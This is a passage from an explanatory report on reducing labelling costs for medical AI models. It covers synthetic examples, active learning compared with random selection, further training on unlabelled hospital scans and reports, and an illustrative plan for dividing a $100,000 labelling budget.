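Those gains come from all 17,477 examples together, so they don't show how much the generated ones added to the original 500. The models had also trained on 48,852 real records of patients with confirmed rare diseases, which few hospitals could match. A developer who copies the method should train one model on the expert examples alone and another on the full set. Generated examples can vary only in ways the language model has already learned, and a training set of them can become repetitive, as may have happened with Yao and colleagues'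 eviction notes.

### Choosing which cases to label

In active learning, software chooses the next cases for an expert to label, usually those the current model is least certain about or those least like the cases it already has. Luo, Yousefirizi and colleagues (2025), in *Physician-in-the-Loop Active Learning in Radiology Artificial Intelligence Workflows*, cite studies in which 5% to 50% of the labels gave about the same accuracy as all of them. Active learning should be compared with labeling the same number of random cases, because a random 20% of the lung nodules described earlier also gave close to the accuracy of the full set.

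*MedCAL-Bench* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared seven selection methods with random selection on seven medical image datasets. The methods chose the first batch of images to label, before any labels existed, using features from 14 foundation models. Random selection beat some of the methods on every dataset, and no method was always best. Six of the seven methods could beat random selection on every dataset with the right foundation model, but a developer would learn which model was right only after labelling the cases. For classification, the best method overall was RepDiv, which picks images that are typical of the unlabelled collection but different from those already chosen.

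*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a separate review from Phuntsho and colleagues', reports larger gains. It describes a chest X-ray study in which a new selection method reached an AUROC of 0.907 with half the labels, compared with 0.657 for random selection and about 0.85 for two older methods. The random result is surprisingly low, given that Khan and colleagues' chest X-ray models scored at least 0.84 on every condition with 8,000 images per disease. This weak baseline may explain much of the gap between the new method and random selection.

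Random selection has also been hard to beat for outlining structures on 3D scans, a different task from diagnosis. *Finally Outshining the Random Baseline* (2026) introduces a method that did better on average across 24 settings. In about 20% of comparisons, it still lost to an improved form of random selection that drew more samples from the relevant parts of the scan.

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, compared methods for choosing which retinal photographs two working ophthalmologists would mark for signs of diabetic eye disease. The training set grew from 81 images to 481 in steps of 50. Random selection was best at the start. By 431 images, a method that combined uncertainty with diversity was ahead, and the researchers recommend switching to such a method once the model has matured. But only 481 images were available, so any two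 selections of 431 share at least 381. The late difference therefore depended on which 50 images each method left out, and three repeated runs are too few to rule out chance.

In the same study, showing the doctors the model's markings did not significantly change their speed across 36 pairs of images, but they confirmed more lesions, mostly tiny ones that are easy to miss. Software can save time on other tasks. In *An artificial intelligence platform for automated measurement and count estimation*, experts took 220 seconds per ovary to measure follicles by hand and worked 2.2 times as fast with the platform.

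Active learning takes time that a count of labels leaves out. The team has to retrain the model between rounds while the experts wait for the next batch, and uncertain cases often take longer to read. If 300 selected cases take six minutes each and 500 random ones take three and a half, each set takes about 30 hours. A diagnostic project can reasonably begin with random cases, then look for the diseases and presentations that its coverage table shows are missing. Rikhye and colleagues' skin study gives better evidence for that kind of targeting than most studies give for selection by uncertainty. The test set should remain a random sample throughout.

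### Improving the base model without labels

A hospital can also train a base model further on its own unlabelled records before fine-tuning. Agarwal and colleagues did this with eight small language models by hiding words in brain MRI reports and training the models to fill them in. They then fine-tuned every model on the same labelled reports. The further training, on 194,467 unlabelled reports from two London hospitals, raised average balanced accuracy from 95.3% to 97.0% at the hospital that supplied the labels and from 91.8% to 95.5% at the other.

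Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of unlabelled reports, and even 1,000 appeared to help. About 5,600 to 12,300 local reports were as useful as 4.4 million American reports on all kinds of scans. The extra training took a median of 33 hours on one graphics processor and removed the differences between the eight models, so money spent on finding the best one would have been wasted.

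Accuracy appeared to level off at about 1,400 labelled reports, but the researchers had only about 1,740 for training, so they could not test far beyond that point. On a harder task with seven kinds of abnormality and only 547 labelled reports, they doubted that accuracy had levelled off.

Ilse, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried the same idea on images in *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models*. They took two public models already trained on chest X-rays and continued training them on 30,000 to 3.5 million X-rays from the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. MedImageInsight learned from images paired with their reports, while RAD-DINO used images alone.

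MedImageInsight became significantly better than its public version at recognising disease on the clinic's own X-rays after training on 30,000 images, while RAD-DINO needed 100,000. Both models needed at least a million images to write better reports. The gains were modest on average. With all 3.5 million images, MedImageInsight's AUPRC rose from 0.503 to 0.528 across all findings, and rose more for rib fractures, from 0.451 to 0.518.

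The smallest run took 20 minutes on 32 graphics processors, which is far cheaper than labelling 30,000 X-rays. But Ilse and colleagues then trained their classifiers on a labelled set with at least 10,000 examples of each finding, so the experiment doesn't show how much unlabelled images help a hospital with a few hundred labels, where the benefit might be larger. Local training can also make a model perform worse on images from other sources. On a public collection from another source, RAD-DINO's average AUPRC fell from 0.602 to 0.577 after training on all the Mayo images.

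The other way to improve accuracy without new labels is to use a stronger base model, which takes a few days of computing to test. Both experiments should come before any large purchase of labels, because they can change the learning curve used to plan it.

### Dividing $100,000

Suppose a hospital wants a model that detects one disease on scans, and has $100,000 and no labelled cases. Obtaining a scan costs $30 and a ten-minute reading costs $20, so a case with one reading costs $50. One patient in 200 has a subtype of the disease that is dangerous to miss. The amounts below are illustrative and based on an assumed error rate of 10% for single readings.

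| Purchase | Cost |
|---|---|
| 500 random test patients, some from another hospital, with two readings each and a third for disagreements | $36,800 |
| 400 random cases with one reading each, 300 for training and 100 for validation | $20,000 |
| Second readings of 100 of those cases, to measure the error rate | $2,000 |
| Computing, to compare base models and train on unlabelled scans | $3,000 |
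| A search of 40,000 old reports, then 150 scans of the rare subtype | $9,500 |
| Reserve | $28,700 |

The test set uses more than a third of the budget. A random sample of 500 patients would include only two or three with the rare subtype, so the hospital should keep 50 of the 150 subtype scans for a separate test and use the other 100 for training. The original reports for these scans can serve as a second opinion.

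The hospital should decide how to spend the reserve after the pilot, because the second readings show whether labels are the problem. If 20% of single readings are wrong, each $1,000 spent re-reading existing cases adds the equivalent of about 10 correct labels, while $1,000 spent on new cases adds 7. If 10% are wrong, re-reading adds about 11 and new cases add 13. If the errors are concentrated in presentations with few training cases, searching for more of those cases is likely to be a better use of the money than either.

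If none of these problems appears and the curve is still rising, the hospital can spend the reserve on 570 more random cases. On the example curve, increasing the training set from 400 to 970 cases would raise AUROC from 0.925 to 0.934, at about $1,750 per extra patient found in the larger clinic above. A test set of 500 patients is too small to confirm a gain of 0.009, so the hospital would have to rely on the fitted curve. If the fit is poor, the hospital could buy 200 cases first and refit the curve before spending the rest.
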